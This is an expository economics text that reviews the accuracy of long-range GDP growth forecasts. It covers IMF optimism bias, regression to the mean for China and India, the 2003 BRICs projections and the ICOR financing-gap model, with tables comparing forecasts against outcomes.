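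Kose and colleagues measure these errors by comparing Consensus Economics' forecast of average growth six to ten years ahead with growth in a single year, so these are not errors in ten-year growth. The 1998 forecast, for example, covered 2004 to 2008. The first four of those years were part of one of the strongest global expansions since the early 1970s, so the forecast could have been too low for the five-year average and still count as too high for 2008.

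As Kose and colleagues acknowledge, the eleven outcomes also all date from the financial crisis or later. If the 2009 miss was about 4 points, the IMF's average miss for that year, it accounts for nearly 0.4 of the 1.2-point average error. The other ten years would then have an average error of about 0.9 points, which is still large.

Long-range forecasts tended to follow recent growth. The average forecast for the world rose from 3.0 percent in 1998 to 3.4 percent in 2007, at the end of the boom, then fell to 2.5 percent by 2018.

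### A benchmark built from past growth

IMF and World Bank staff forecast growth up to 20 years ahead for low-income countries to judge whether governments can repay their debts. Forecasts that are too optimistic can make those debts look safer than they are. Ho and Mauro (2015), in *Prognosis*, describe a government whose debt would stay at 50 percent of GDP if the growth forecast were right. If growth is one percentage point a year lower than forecast and the government does not respond, debt passes 70 percent of GDP after ten years and 120 percent after 20.

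*Growth—Now and Forever?* (Ho and Mauro 2016, first released in 2014) tests 308 of these forecasts, covering 70 countries, for optimism. The forecasts date from 2006 to 2013, so 20 years of outcomes were not yet available, and the paper compares them with a statistical benchmark instead.

They built it from the growth of GDP per person in 142 countries between 1950 and 2010. For each country they related average growth over ten years to average growth over the previous ten, which gave

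growth in the next decade = 1.26 + 0.31 × growth in the last decade.

The 0.31 means that less than a third of the difference in growth between two countries typically lasts into the next decade. They then fitted the same kind of line to the staff's ten-year forecasts, after converting these to growth per person, and got

staff forecast = 2.2 + 0.37 × growth in the last decade.

The table applies both lines to three countries, with growth in percent a year.

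| Growth in the last decade | Benchmark | Typical staff forecast | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2.4 (the sample average) | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 6.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 1.3 |

The staff gave slightly too much weight to past growth, but most of the gap between their forecasts and the benchmark is the same for slow and fast growers. The typical staff forecast has growth speeding up in any country that recently grew by less than about 3.5 percent a year, compared with 1.8 percent in the benchmark.

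The gap was smaller for forecasts three and five years ahead and larger for those 20 years ahead. Ho and Mauro found gaps of similar size in ten-year forecasts from Consensus Economics and from the OECD, which uses one formal model for every country. Optimistic judgement by individual IMF economists therefore cannot fully explain the gap.

The gap between the forecast and this benchmark is not a forecast error, however, and the benchmark is far from exact. Ho and Mauro also estimated the relationship separately for each decade. For a country that had grown 2.4 percent a year, those estimates imply growth of 1.1 percent in the 1980s and 2.8 percent in the 2000s, compared with 2.0 percent from the pooled estimate. The staff's 3.1 percent looks much less optimistic beside the 2.8 percent for the 2000s, the most recent decade at the time of the forecast.

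The benchmark is also a poor guide to any single country. Past growth explains only 11 percent of the variation in the next decade's growth, so the 95 percent range for one country must be several times wider than the 2.7 to 3.5 percent that Ho and Mauro give for the country that grew 6 percent. Their range can only describe the average of many such countries.

### How IMF errors change with the horizon

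The forecasts in the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's twice-yearly report, run five years ahead and can be checked against outcomes. Ho and Mauro compared April forecasts for 188 countries with actual growth, leaving out forecasts from 2008 onwards. On average, growth forecasts were too high by 0.06 percentage points for the current year, about 0.2 points for the next year, 0.3 points two years ahead and 0.34 points three to five years ahead. Together, these errors would leave the forecast level of GDP about 1.6 percent too high by the fifth year.

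Most of the increase comes in the first two years, and the bias then levels off. *An Assessment of IMF Medium-Term Forecasts of GDP Growth* (de Resende, 2014), a study for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, even found that the bias shrank at longer horizons. With the countries pooled, forecasts were too high by 0.5 percentage points three years ahead, 0.4 four years ahead and 0.3 five years ahead, though outliers and differences in the years covered partly explain the decline. The evidence that IMF forecasts become more optimistic at longer horizons is therefore good for the first two or three years and weak after that.

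The bias also varies between countries. De Resende found that five-year-ahead forecasts were too high on average for almost three-quarters of countries, but that the bias was statistically significant in only 18 to 25 percent. With fewer than 20 forecasts per country, a moderate bias is hard to detect. For the Middle East and Central Asia, where many countries export oil, the forecasts were too low by about 0.6 percentage points.

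Forecasts for countries that borrowed from the IMF at some point in the period were 0.3 to 0.5 points more optimistic than those for other countries. IMF staff assume that borrowers will carry out the reforms they promise, which does not always happen. Political incentives may add to the optimism.

Like CBO, IMF economists have assumed that output returns to its potential level, informally allowing five years for this, which is too optimistic when a slump lasts longer. De Resende found a weak but statistically significant correlation between forecast output gaps and later errors, which suggests that the rule contributed to the bias.

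### Comparisons with simple rules

Professional forecasts for many countries have had trouble beating simple methods since at least the 1990s. Kraay and Monokroussos (1999), in *Growth forecasts using time series and growth models*, tested two methods of forecasting GDP per person in a large sample of rich and poor countries. One used a statistical model to extrapolate each country's own history, and the other used the characteristics of many countries to predict growth. Both did about as well as the forecasts in the World Bank's Unified Survey, and the differences between methods were small compared with their errors.

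De Resende's results are more favorable to the forecasters. For forecasts five years ahead, the IMF's RMSE was 14 percent lower than that of a random walk, 16 percent lower than that of a straight trend line and 26 percent lower than that of a five-year average. Consensus forecasts did slightly better than the IMF's. Among 39 economies, the consensus had the lower RMSE in 20 for the spring forecasts and in 25 for the autumn forecasts, but few of the differences were statistically significant.

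All the naive rules in that comparison extrapolate a country's own recent growth. A war, a debt crisis or an oil boom can distort that growth for years, so these rules are easy to beat.

*Overfitting in Judgment-based Economic Forecasts* (Hellwig, 2018) uses a harder benchmark, which gives every country the same forecast, the average growth rate of all countries since 1970, calculated only from data available at the time. The IMF's forecasts were much more accurate for the current year, but their advantage shrank as the horizon lengthened. Five years ahead, the world average had a slightly lower average squared error than the IMF's forecasts, although the difference was not statistically significant.

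Hellwig attributes this to overfitting, which means treating accidental features of past data as if they were reliable guides to the future. An economist who has studied one country closely can find a plausible story in a few decades of its history, but much of that story may be chance. Hellwig tests for overfitting by estimating

outcome = α + β × forecast.

If β is 1, a country with a forecast one point higher than another's grows one point faster on average. If β is below 1, the forecasts differ too much between countries and should move towards the average. For five-year-ahead forecasts of low-income countries, the best correction shrank the differences by almost half. Two such countries with forecasts of 3 and 7 percent would typically end up a little over 2 points apart, instead of 4.

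Forecasts for advanced economies showed no systematic overfitting in single-year growth rates, but some in total growth over five years. Advanced economies have longer and less volatile growth records, and IMF staff can compare their forecasts for these countries with many others. Yet de Resende found that the average bias five years ahead was larger for advanced economies (0.7 points) than for low-income ones (0.3 points). This is possible because forecasters can get the differences between rich countries roughly right and still be too optimistic about all of them.

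Hellwig also tested a statistical model that starts with a short list of predictors, including past growth, population growth and the exchange rate, and keeps only those that improve its forecasts. In a backtest, its five-year-ahead forecasts were significantly more accurate than the IMF's, with almost all of the gain coming from low-income countries. The IMF's economists had given too much weight to the latest year's growth and to investment, and too little to the exchange rate adjusted for prices.

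Ho and Mauro's benchmark also did better than the IMF on median error five years ahead, at −0.08 points against +0.34. This comparison is less convincing than Hellwig's because it was not a true backtest. Ho and Mauro estimated the benchmark on data up to 2010 and then tested it on forecasts made from 1990 onwards.

### The IMF's falling forecast for the world

The IMF has lowered its five-year-ahead forecast of world growth by more than a third since 2008. The table gives approximate forecasts, in percent, from successive issues of the *World Economic Outlook* and compares each with growth in its target year.

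| Forecast published | Target year | Forecast | Outcome | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | 2013 | 4.9 | 3.4 | +1.5 |
| April 2013 | 2018 | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.9 |
| April 2018 | 2023 | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| October 2020 | 2025 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| April 2026 | Medium term | 3.2 | | |

The 2025 outcome is the IMF's October 2026 estimate, which 耿 and 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*. World growth was between 3.4 and 3.6 percent in all four target years, so nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from lower forecasts. The IMF took about ten years to lower its forecast to the actual growth rate.

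The IMF's five-year-ahead forecast of world growth reached its lowest point, 3.0 percent, in April 2023. In April 2026 the IMF expected growth of 3.2 percent in 2027 and about the same in the medium term, below the 2000 to 2019 average of 3.7 percent. It blamed the slower growth on structural problems and the splitting of the world economy into rival blocs, but said productivity gains from artificial intelligence could raise growth. In October it forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027.

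The IMF's forecasts for world growth are higher than the consensus forecasts, probably because its headline figure weights countries by the purchasing power of their incomes, which gives fast-growing poorer countries a larger share. At market exchange rates, the IMF (2026) expected growth of only 2.6 percent in both 2026 and 2027.

### Bad shocks or bad method?

Forecasters can argue that their methods were sound and that the world had an unusual number of crises. De Resende's results partly support this. When he removed the effects of the recessions that began around 1997, 2001 and 2009, the bias in five-year-ahead forecasts disappeared. The bias fell to 0.1–0.2 points in four-year-ahead forecasts and 0.2–0.3 points in three-year-ahead forecasts.

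The average error in his year-by-year figures depends heavily on a few bad years. Averaged across countries, the IMF's spring forecasts five years ahead were too high by 0.46 percentage points between 1995 and 2011. They were too high in ten of the 17 years and too low in seven, and the median year's error was only 0.1 points. The forecast for 2009 was 4.2 points too high, and leaving out that year cuts the average error to 0.2 points.

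But removing only recessions is one-sided, because the sample also contains the boom of 2004 to 2007, when growth exceeded the IMF's forecast every year. Leaving out those four years as well as 2009 brings the average error back to about 0.5 points. Leaving out only the best and worst years gives an average error of 0.3 points.

Recessions also happen regularly, so a forecast of average growth should allow for them even though nobody can predict their dates. If an economy grows 4 percent in nine years out of ten and shrinks 2 percent in the tenth, its average growth is 3.4 percent. A forecast of 4 percent every year would be exactly right in nine of those years but 0.6 points too high on average. According to Hellwig, the IMF instructs its economists to forecast the most likely outcome, which in this example is 4 percent. Ho and Mauro make the related point that forecasts for poorer countries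 rarely include the chance of another civil war or political crisis.

Forecasters who try to predict a normal year will predictably make an average error of this kind, even if each recession is bad luck. Their forecasts may be reasonable descriptions of a normal year, but a government planning its debts needs a forecast of average growth, including the bad years.

Shocks do not explain all of the errors either. A worldwide recession lowers growth in most countries at once, so it cannot easily explain why the IMF's forecasts exaggerated the differences between low-income countries. The IMF's forecasts of world growth were also too high for 2013, 2018 and 2023, none of which was a year of global recession. The error for 2018 is the hardest to attribute to a shock, because the IMF made that forecast in 2013, more than four years after the financial crisis began, and it was still almost a percentage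 point too high.

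## Forecasts for China and India, and the tendency of fast growth to fade

IMF staff exaggerated how much growth would differ between low-income countries, and that mistake matters most when a country has been growing much faster than the rest. China and India were the largest such countries in the early 2010s. From 2000 to 2010, GDP per person grew 9.7 percent a year in China and 6.0 percent in India, compared with a long-run average of about 2 percent across all countries. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) calculated that if those rates lasted until 2033, the two economies would together add $42 trillion more to their GDP than if they slowed down as fast-growing countries usually had.

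### From past growth to a forecast

Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually fast or slow growth to be followed by growth nearer the average. As a forecasting rule it reads

ĝ_next = ḡ + β·(g_past − ḡ),

where ḡ is average growth across countries, g_past is the country's own growth over the last decade, and β is the persistence coefficient, the share of the country's lead or lag that survives into the next decade. A β of 1 is pure extrapolation. A β of 0 gives every country the same forecast.

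Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, both at Harvard, estimated β from growth in GDP per person in up to 142 countries since 1950. For the two most recent decades they got

growth in 2000–2010 = 2.3 + 0.205 × growth in 1990–2000.

This is the same rule with the average, ḡ, equal to 2.9 percent, because 2.3 / (1 − 0.205) = 2.9. China's growth of 9.7 percent was 6.8 points above that average. The rule carries forward about a fifth of the gap, or 1.4 points, so the forecast for China's next decade is 2.9 + 1.4 = 4.3 percent a year. The same calculation gives 3.5 percent for India.

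An earlier draft, *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers 2013), describes the rule as the world average plus the country's current growth rate scaled by 0.2 to 0.3. Taken literally, this would forecast growth of 2.4 to 2.6 percent for a country already growing at a world average of 2 percent, so the scaling has to apply to the gap between the country's growth rate and the average.

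The coefficient was low in every pair of neighbouring decades since the 1950s, ranging from 0.21 to 0.38, which is consistent with the 0.31 in Ho and Mauro's benchmark. Past growth explained only 6 to 13 percent of the variation in the next decade's growth. Using 20-year periods raised that share to at most 21 percent. The correlation was close to zero between decades with a 20-year gap, such as the 1970s and the 2000s.

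When a country grows at nearly the average rate, extrapolation and regression to the mean give almost the same forecast. Pritchett and Summers extrapolated Denmark's growth rate from before and during the First World War, 1.9 percent a year, and came within about 1 percent of its GDP per person in 2010. They argue that such successes, including the well-known one for the United States, have given economists a misleading habit of extrapolating.

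### Luck, policy and the 1993 finding

The low persistence of growth was already an established result. In *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, Easterly, Kremer, Pritchett and Summers (1993) found that growth in output per worker had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 from one decade to the next. Country characteristics that economists used to explain growth, such as schooling, had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, so they were too stable to be the main cause of such unstable growth. They traced part of the instability to shocks, above all changes in the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports.

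The impression that some countries are simply fast growers came largely from a few cases. Removing Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana from the sample halved the correlation between countries' growth rates in 1960–73 and 1974–88.

The 1993 paper also derives β from a simple model, in which each country has a permanent growth rate of its own and each decade adds a random shock:

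β = σ_e² / (σ_e² + σ_ε²).

Here σ_e² is the variance of the permanent rates across countries and σ_ε² is the variance of the shocks. If β is one third, shocks have twice the variance of the permanent differences. The best forecast is a weighted average of the country's own past growth and the average growth of all the others. The weight on its own past is nβ / (1 + (n − 1)β) with n decades of data, so it rises with the length of the record and is 0.6 for three decades when β is one third.

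This matters for China because its fast growth had lasted more than 30 years, averaging about 8.2 percent a year from 1977 to 2010 in the data that Pritchett and Summers used to date growth episodes. With average growth of 2 percent for all countries, the forecast is 2 + 0.6 × 6.2 = 5.7 percent, well above the 4.3 percent forecast from a single decade of growth.

The data only partly support giving extra weight to a longer record. If permanent differences were the only source of persistence, growth in the 1970s would predict growth in the 2000s as well as it predicted growth in the 1980s, but it did not. A regression on growth in the two previous decades gave coefficients of 0.27 on the more recent decade and 0.16 on the earlier one, a combined weight of 0.43.

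### How episodes of fast growth end

Pritchett and Summers also used a statistical method to split each country's history into periods of at least eight years with different average growth rates. In 28 of these periods, GDP per person grew more than 6 percent a year. Seven were still under way when the data ended in 2010. Of the other 21, 19 ended in slower growth, while growth sped up further in South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991.

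The median episode of fast growth lasted nine years, and median growth in the period that followed was 2.1 percent a year, about the world average. The main example is Brazil, where GDP per person grew 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980, short of the 6 percent threshold, and then hardly grew for 22 years. China's run of 33 years was already the longest on record, just ahead of Taiwan's 32.

The finding that fast growth ends abruptly is partly a result of how the method defines a slowdown. After an acceleration, it counts a slowdown as a new episode only if growth falls by at least 3 percentage points, so it may never record an ending for a country that slows a little every year. Among the 19 recorded slowdowns, only Cyprus's was smaller than 3 points. China's growth per person fell gradually after 2010, a pattern that could not have been predicted from the list of abrupt endings. On the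 official figures, it went from 6.8 percent in 2014 to 5.6 percent in 2019.

Pritchett and Summers found that a country's growth rate predicted a slowdown much better than its income did, contrary to a popular theory of the time that countries get stuck at middle incomes. They estimated that a country with China's income but an average growth rate had a 4.5 percent chance of a sharp deceleration around any given year. At China's actual growth rate the chance was 14.4 percent, and raising income to $20,000 per person added only about one percentage point.

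They thought China's politics made a sudden stop in growth more likely, because investors there relied on relationships with officials that a change of power could upset. In 22 countries that moved quickly towards democracy after a decade of above-average growth, growth fell in all but one, by a median of 3 percentage points. They did not forecast such a transition in China, and none has happened.

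### Scoring the forecasts for 2014 to 2024

Official forecasts at the time assumed a slowdown in China but little or none in India. In October 2013, the IMF forecast that GDP per person would grow 6.5 percent a year in China and 5.1 percent in India from 2014 to 2018. The OECD had forecast annual growth of 6.6 percent for China and 6.7 percent for India from 2011 to 2030. Across all countries, if one had grown 1 percentage point faster than another in the past, the IMF's forecasts implied that it would grow 0.48 points faster on average over the next five years. Historically, the average over similar periods was 0.26 points.

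Pritchett and Summers added each country's income level to the regression for their preferred forecasts, to allow for poorer countries catching up. This raised the ten-year forecast to 5.0 percent for China and 4.2 percent for India.

China's GDP per person grew about 5.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2024, according to World Bank figures in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Constant GDP per capita for China*. India's grew about 4.9 percent a year on official figures. The table compares each forecast with these outcomes, in percent a year, with errors in brackets. It assumes that the IMF's forecast rates for 2014 to 2018 continued through 2024.

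| Forecast of growth in GDP per person | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation of 2000–2010 | 9.7 (+4.2) | 6.0 (+1.1) |
| OECD, 2012 | 6.6 (+1.1) | 6.7 (+1.8) |
| IMF, October 2013 | 6.5 (+1.0) | 5.1 (+0.2) |
| Regression to the mean, with income level | 5.0 (−0.5) | 4.2 (−0.7) |
| Regression to the mean, past growth only | 4.3 (−1.2) | 3.5 (−1.4) |
| World average | 2.0 (−3.5) | 2.0 (−2.9) |
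| Actual, official data | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The forecast that combined regression to the mean with the income level came closest for China, and the IMF's forecast came closest for India. Pure extrapolation overestimated China's growth by more than four percentage points a year, which over ten years overstates GDP per person by almost 50 percent.

India's result depends on whether the pandemic is included. Indian growth per person averaged about 6 percent from 2014 to 2018, the years the IMF's forecast covered, so that forecast was nearly a percentage point too low and pure extrapolation was almost exactly right. Growth then slowed in 2019, and GDP fell in 2020. The IMF's forecast for China over the same five years was within about 0.1 points of actual growth.

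The choice of regression also affects the score. When Pritchett and Summers let persistence vary with the size of the country, their growth forecasts were only 2.8 to 3.3 percent for China and 3.0 to 3.7 percent for India. The version that did best benefited from an income effect that they acknowledged was unusually strong in the 2000s.

Regression to the mean would have failed badly for China a decade earlier. By 2000, GDP per person had been growing about 8 percent a year, so a forecaster using a β of 0.3 and an average of 2 percent would have forecast 3.8 percent. Actual growth was 9.7 percent. The rule keeps errors small on average across many countries and decades, but some countries will grow faster than it predicts for a long time.

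Pritchett and Summers's longer forecast, 3.9 percent a year for China from 2013 to 2033, now looks too low. Official growth averaged about 5.7 percent in the first ten of those years, so it would have to average only about 2 percent in the next ten for the forecast to be right. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) forecasts total growth of 4.2 to 4.3 percent a year for 2026 to 2028, and growth per person would be higher because China's population is shrinking.

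### If the Chinese figures are wrong

These scores for China rely on official GDP, which economists have disputed for decades. Local governments supply much of the data, and their officials have had reason to exaggerate because their careers depended partly on meeting growth targets. Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, re-estimated output from value-added tax records, which are harder to inflate. They concluded that official growth was about 1.7 percentage points a year too high between 2008 and 2016. Rhodium Group, a research firm, put growth in 2024 at 2.4 to 2.8 percent, compared with the official 5.0 percent.

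By contrast, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*, found evidence consistent with growth above the official rate. They combined several Chinese economic indicators, using satellite measurements of night-time light to decide how much weight to give each one.

If the official figures were 1.7 points too high throughout the decade, GDP per person grew about 3.8 percent a year. The regression with the income level would then have been 1.2 points too high, the simpler regression 0.5 points, the IMF's path 2.7 points, and extrapolation almost six points. Exaggerated statistics would therefore strengthen the case for regression to the mean, although they would also mean that China slowed more than the preferred version predicted.

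If the official rate instead understated true growth by even a quarter of a percentage point, the IMF's forecast of 6.5 percent would have been closer to the truth than the regression's 5.0 percent, because the midpoint between the two is about 5.7 percent.

### The BRICs projections of 2003

Ten years before the debate over China's slowdown, the investment bank Goldman Sachs projected growth to 2050 in Brazil, Russia, India and China, which it called the BRICs. Wilson and Purushothaman (2003), in *Dreaming With BRICs*, used growth accounting, with census projections for labour and assumed investment rates for capital. Productivity growth depended on the gap with the United States:

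productivity growth = 1.3 − 1.5 × ln(country's income / US income).

In Wilson and Purushothaman's model, productivity grows 3.4 percent a year in a country at a quarter of American income, and 2.3 percent once the country reaches half. Growth therefore slows gradually as a country catches up, whatever its past growth. They assumed slower catch-up in Brazil and India for the first 20 years because of weaker education and infrastructure.

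The table compares their year-by-year projections of total GDP growth with official rates, in percent a year. The official rates are approximate because statisticians have revised them several times, especially in India.

| Country | Projected, 2003–2013 | Actual | Error | Projected, 2013–2023 | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.1 | 4.0 | +0.1 | 3.8 | 0.5 | +3.3 |
| Russia | 4.5 | 4.1 | +0.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 | +2.3 |
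| India | 6.1 | 6.8 | −0.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 | −0.3 |
| China | 7.0 | 10.3 | −3.3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |

The projections for China were too low in both decades, and its economy was about 50 percent larger in 2023 than Wilson and Purushothaman had projected. India also grew faster than projected in both decades, though by a much smaller margin. Brazil's growth matched the projection almost exactly for ten years and then nearly stopped, leaving its economy more than a quarter smaller than projected. Russia followed a similar path.

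Wilson and Purushothaman had warned that simple extrapolation gives silly answers over long periods, using China's 8 percent growth as their example. From 2003 to 2023, China grew 8.1 percent a year. The match over 20 years was a coincidence, because extrapolation would have been 2.3 points too low in the first decade and 2.0 points too high in the second. Their model's errors did not offset each other in this way.

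They backtested the model on 11 countries from 1960 to 2000, using actual population data that no forecaster in 1960 would have had. Its forecasts were accurate for rich countries, too high for Brazil, Argentina and India, and too low for the Asian economies that grew fastest. The errors after 2003 followed the same pattern, except that the forecast for India was too low.

Daly and Gedminas (2022), reviewing Goldman Sachs's record in *The Path to 2075*, say the bank's 2003 projections underestimated how fast most emerging economies would catch up over the next decade. Its 2011 projections were too high, by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2019. Russia and Brazil were among the largest misses, while China grew as projected and India slightly faster.

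### Should poor countries slow to the world average?

Writing on the East Asia Forum website in December 2014, Paul Hubbard, an economist on leave from the Australian Treasury, objected to Pritchett and Summers's argument. The Australian government had forecast total growth of 7 percent a year in China and 6.75 percent in India until 2025. Hubbard accepted that Chinese growth would slow but thought it would not settle at 2 to 3 percent any time soon.

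Hubbard's main point was that the average country is the wrong comparison for China. China's income in 1978 was below that of the United States in 1820, and a country so far behind can grow quickly by adopting existing technology. China had also changed its institutions in the late 1970s, and a regression on past growth could not have predicted the result. Hubbard thought China could reach about two-thirds of American productivity with its existing institutions. He called Denmark irrelevant because it was already rich in 1910.

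Easterly and colleagues gave a theoretical version of this objection in their 1993 paper. If technology spreads worldwide and a country's policies determine its income relative to the leading economies, a country grows fast while it is far below the income level its policies can support. Growth can stay fast for decades after a major reform, then fade as the gap closes. They suggested that the East Asian successes and Botswana might be examples.

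The effect of catch-up on a ten-year forecast depends on its speed. A country might start with a quarter of American income, roughly China's position in 2014, and move towards two-thirds of it while American income grows 1.9 percent a year. If the country closes 1 percent of the remaining gap each year, measured in logarithms, it grows about 2.8 percent a year over the decade. If it closes 3 percent, it grows about 4.4 percent. To match China's official growth rate of 5.5 percent, it would have to close nearly 5 percent a year, several times the speed that Müller and colleagues estimated for countries in general.

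Pritchett and Summers anticipated this argument, noting that poorer countries had not usually grown faster. For most of the period they studied, the income effect in their regressions was small and slightly favoured richer countries. It strongly favoured poorer ones only towards the end, when it added 1.5 percentage points a year to China's predicted growth and 2.0 to India's. Daly and Gedminas found the same change in 122 economies. Poor countries other than China and India did not catch up in the 1980s or 1990s, but they did in the 2000s and, more slowly, in the 2010s.

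The results since 2014 partly support Hubbard. China and India both grew far faster than the 2 percent average, and allowing for their low incomes cut the regression's error by about 0.7 points for each. But the Australian forecasts he cited were also too high, by about 1.2 points for China and 0.8 for India up to 2024. Brazil and Russia were much poorer than the United States in 2013 too, but they grew more slowly than it did over the next ten years.

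## Projecting growth from investment with a fixed capital–output ratio

Wilson and Purushothaman's model of the BRICs combined labour, capital and productivity. For decades, economists at development banks used a much simpler rule that forecasts growth from investment alone:

growth = (investment / GDP) / ICOR.

ICOR stands for incremental capital–output ratio, the extra capital that goes with one extra unit of yearly output. With investment at 20 percent of GDP and an ICOR of 4, forecast growth is 20 / 4 = 5 percent a year. If investment rises to 28 percent of GDP, forecast growth rises to 7 percent.

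A constant-ratio model assumes that each extra dollar of yearly output takes a fixed amount of extra capital, called the incremental capital–output ratio (ICOR). If the ICOR is 4, the model projects that an economy with a GDP of $100 that invests $20 will produce $5 more the next year. The formula leaves out workers, skills and technology. It also counts investment that only replaces worn-out equipment as new capital, unless the ICOR already allows for it.

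### The investment and aid a country "needed"

Planners usually applied the rule in reverse. They chose a growth target, multiplied it by the ICOR to get the investment required, and subtracted domestic saving and private finance from abroad. The remainder was the "financing gap", which they asked aid donors to fill.

Easterly (1999), in *The Ghost of Financing Gap*, documents many such calculations. In 1996 World Bank economists set Uganda a growth target of 7 percent and assumed an ICOR of 3, which requires investment of 21 percent of GDP. If saving and private finance had come to 10 percent of GDP, the financing gap would have been 11 percent. A Swedish aid study of Vietnam used the same ICOR to conclude that growth of 9 to 10 percent needed investment of around 30 percent of GDP.

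More than 90 percent of the World Bank's country economists used some version of the method in the 1990s, and the IMF taught it to officials from developing countries. The investment it calls for depends heavily on the incremental capital–output ratio (ICOR), for which economists commonly cited values between 2 and 5. At those values, a 7 percent growth target requires investment of 14 to 35 percent of GDP.

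### From Harrod and Domar to the World Bank

Economists call this the Harrod–Domar rule, after Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, but neither of them designed it to forecast growth in poor countries. Domar (1946), in *Capital Expansion, Rate of Growth, and Employment*, was concerned with unemployment in the United States. Investment adds to what an economy can produce, but it adds to demand only while firms are spending the money. To keep new factories busy, investment therefore has to keep growing, and so does income. In Domar's model the necessary rate is

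required growth = (saving / income) / ICOR.

Domar's formula uses the same arithmetic as the planners' rule, but it gives the growth an economy needs to avoid idle capacity, not a forecast of the growth it will achieve. A higher saving rate raises the growth required, so Domar generally regarded saving as a danger to full employment.

In *Beyond capital fundamentalism*, Boianovsky (2015) traces the planners' version to Hans Singer, a United Nations economist. In 1952 Singer multiplied the saving rate by the output that each unit of investment produces, then subtracted population growth to get growth per person. A 1960 UN report by a group of experts under the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen treated an incremental capital–output ratio of about 3 as fairly stable. In 1971 World Bank economists put the method on a computer, with a one-year lag between investment and growth.

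Domar came to reject this use of the formula. In 1957 he criticised planners who put plausible saving rates and capital ratios into it and assumed that development was assured. A few years later he found that the American capital–output ratio had been fairly stable, but warned that this did not show capital had caused the growth, because the ratio could be "a relatively passive result" of saving and technological progress. In 1966 he wrote that economic development was essentially a human problem, not a capital one.

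### Easterly's test

William Easterly, then an economist at the World Bank, had helped extend the Bank's version of the model. He separately tested its links from aid to investment and from investment to growth. If aid fills a gap in investment, each extra dollar of aid should raise investment by at least a dollar. If the ICOR is fixed, growth should rise in proportion to the previous year's investment.

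Easterly tested the first link by comparing investment with aid, both as shares of GDP, in 88 countries from 1965 to 1995. A country passed if the relationship was statistically significant and investment rose at least one for one with aid. He tested the second link by comparing growth with the previous year's investment share in 138 countries from 1950 to 1992. To pass, a country needed a significant positive relationship, an ICOR between 2 and 5, and a constant term not significantly different from zero, because the rule has none.

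| Number of countries | Aid to investment | Investment to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 88 | 138 |
| Positive relationship | 35 | 77 |
| Positive and significant | 17 | 11 |
| Negative relationship | 53 | 61 |
| Negative and significant | 36 | 10 |
| Passed every condition | 6 | 4 |

Hong Kong, China, Tunisia, Morocco, Malta and Sri Lanka passed the first test, though Hong Kong and China received almost no aid. Israel, Liberia, Réunion and Tunisia passed the second. Only Tunisia passed both, and Easterly notes that chance alone could easily produce one success.

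The negative results for aid do not show that aid reduces investment, because, as Easterly points out, a drought can cut investment and bring in aid in the same year. But the planners expected aid to finance new investment, not to help countries through droughts, so their forecasts were wrong whatever the cause.

Many countries would fail the second test even if the rule were true. Suppose the ICOR is 4, so that each extra point of investment adds 0.25 points to growth. Suppose also that other influences on a country's growth have a standard deviation of 5 points and its investment share has one of 4 points. With 36 years of data, the median in the sample, only about a fifth of countries would show a significant positive relationship. But under the same assumptions, only about 16 of the 138 countries would show a negative relationship by chance. Easterly found 61, not far from the half expected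 if last year's investment did not help predict this year's growth.

Easterly also combined the two links to work out how rich each country would have become if the model had been right, using an ICOR of 3.5:

growth per person = (initial investment share + rise in aid share) / 3.5 − population growth.

If a country starts with investment at 25 percent of GDP, receives additional aid worth 10 percent of GDP and has population growth of 3 percent a year, its income per person should grow 7 percent a year and be more than seven times as high after 30 years.

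For Zambia, which had high initial investment and received a great deal of aid, the formula predicts an income of about $20,000 per person by the 1990s, typical of an industrialised country, but Zambia was one of the poorest countries in the world. Its investment share fell as aid rose, and what it did invest brought little growth.

Zambia was one of the worst cases, but the formula did badly in general. For 1961 to 1992 it predicted very fast growth in Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Jamaica and Mozambique, whose economies did terribly, and it failed to predict the fast growth of Hong Kong, Singapore and Thailand. Across all the aid recipients, the correlation between predicted and actual growth was slightly negative. Because this comparison covers three decades, it is more relevant to ten-year forecasts than the year-by-year tests are, but it can't separate errors in the assumed link between aid and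 investment from errors in the link between investment and growth.

### Why the ratio does not stay fixed

Forecasters usually estimate the ICOR by dividing a country's recent investment share by its recent growth. With investment at 20 percent of GDP, growth of 5 percent gives an ICOR of 4, growth of 2 percent gives 10, and growth of 0.5 percent gives 40. In a recession the ICOR is negative. The ICOR can vary this much from year to year even if the investment is no different.

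An ICOR estimated in this way brings past growth back into the forecast. Substituting it into the rule gives

forecast growth = past growth × (new investment share / old investment share).

If the investment share does not change, the rule repeats past growth, so it will fail where trend extrapolation fails, as it did for China after 2010. A forecaster can avoid this by using a standard ICOR for every country, but then all countries with the same investment share get the same forecast, however different their prospects.

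In 1966 the economist Harvey Leibenstein compared ICORs and growth rates in 18 countries and found that the ICOR was lower when growth was faster. He concluded that growth determined the ICOR, rather than the reverse. Part of that pattern is automatic because growth is the denominator of the ICOR, and for the same reason a forecaster cannot treat the ICOR as independent of growth.

The second reason is diminishing returns to capital. A worker's first machine usually adds more output than a fifth machine does. Robert Solow built this into his 1956 growth model, in which output depends on capital K, labour L and a technology level A that makes labour more productive:

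Y = K^(1/3) · (A·L)^(2/3).

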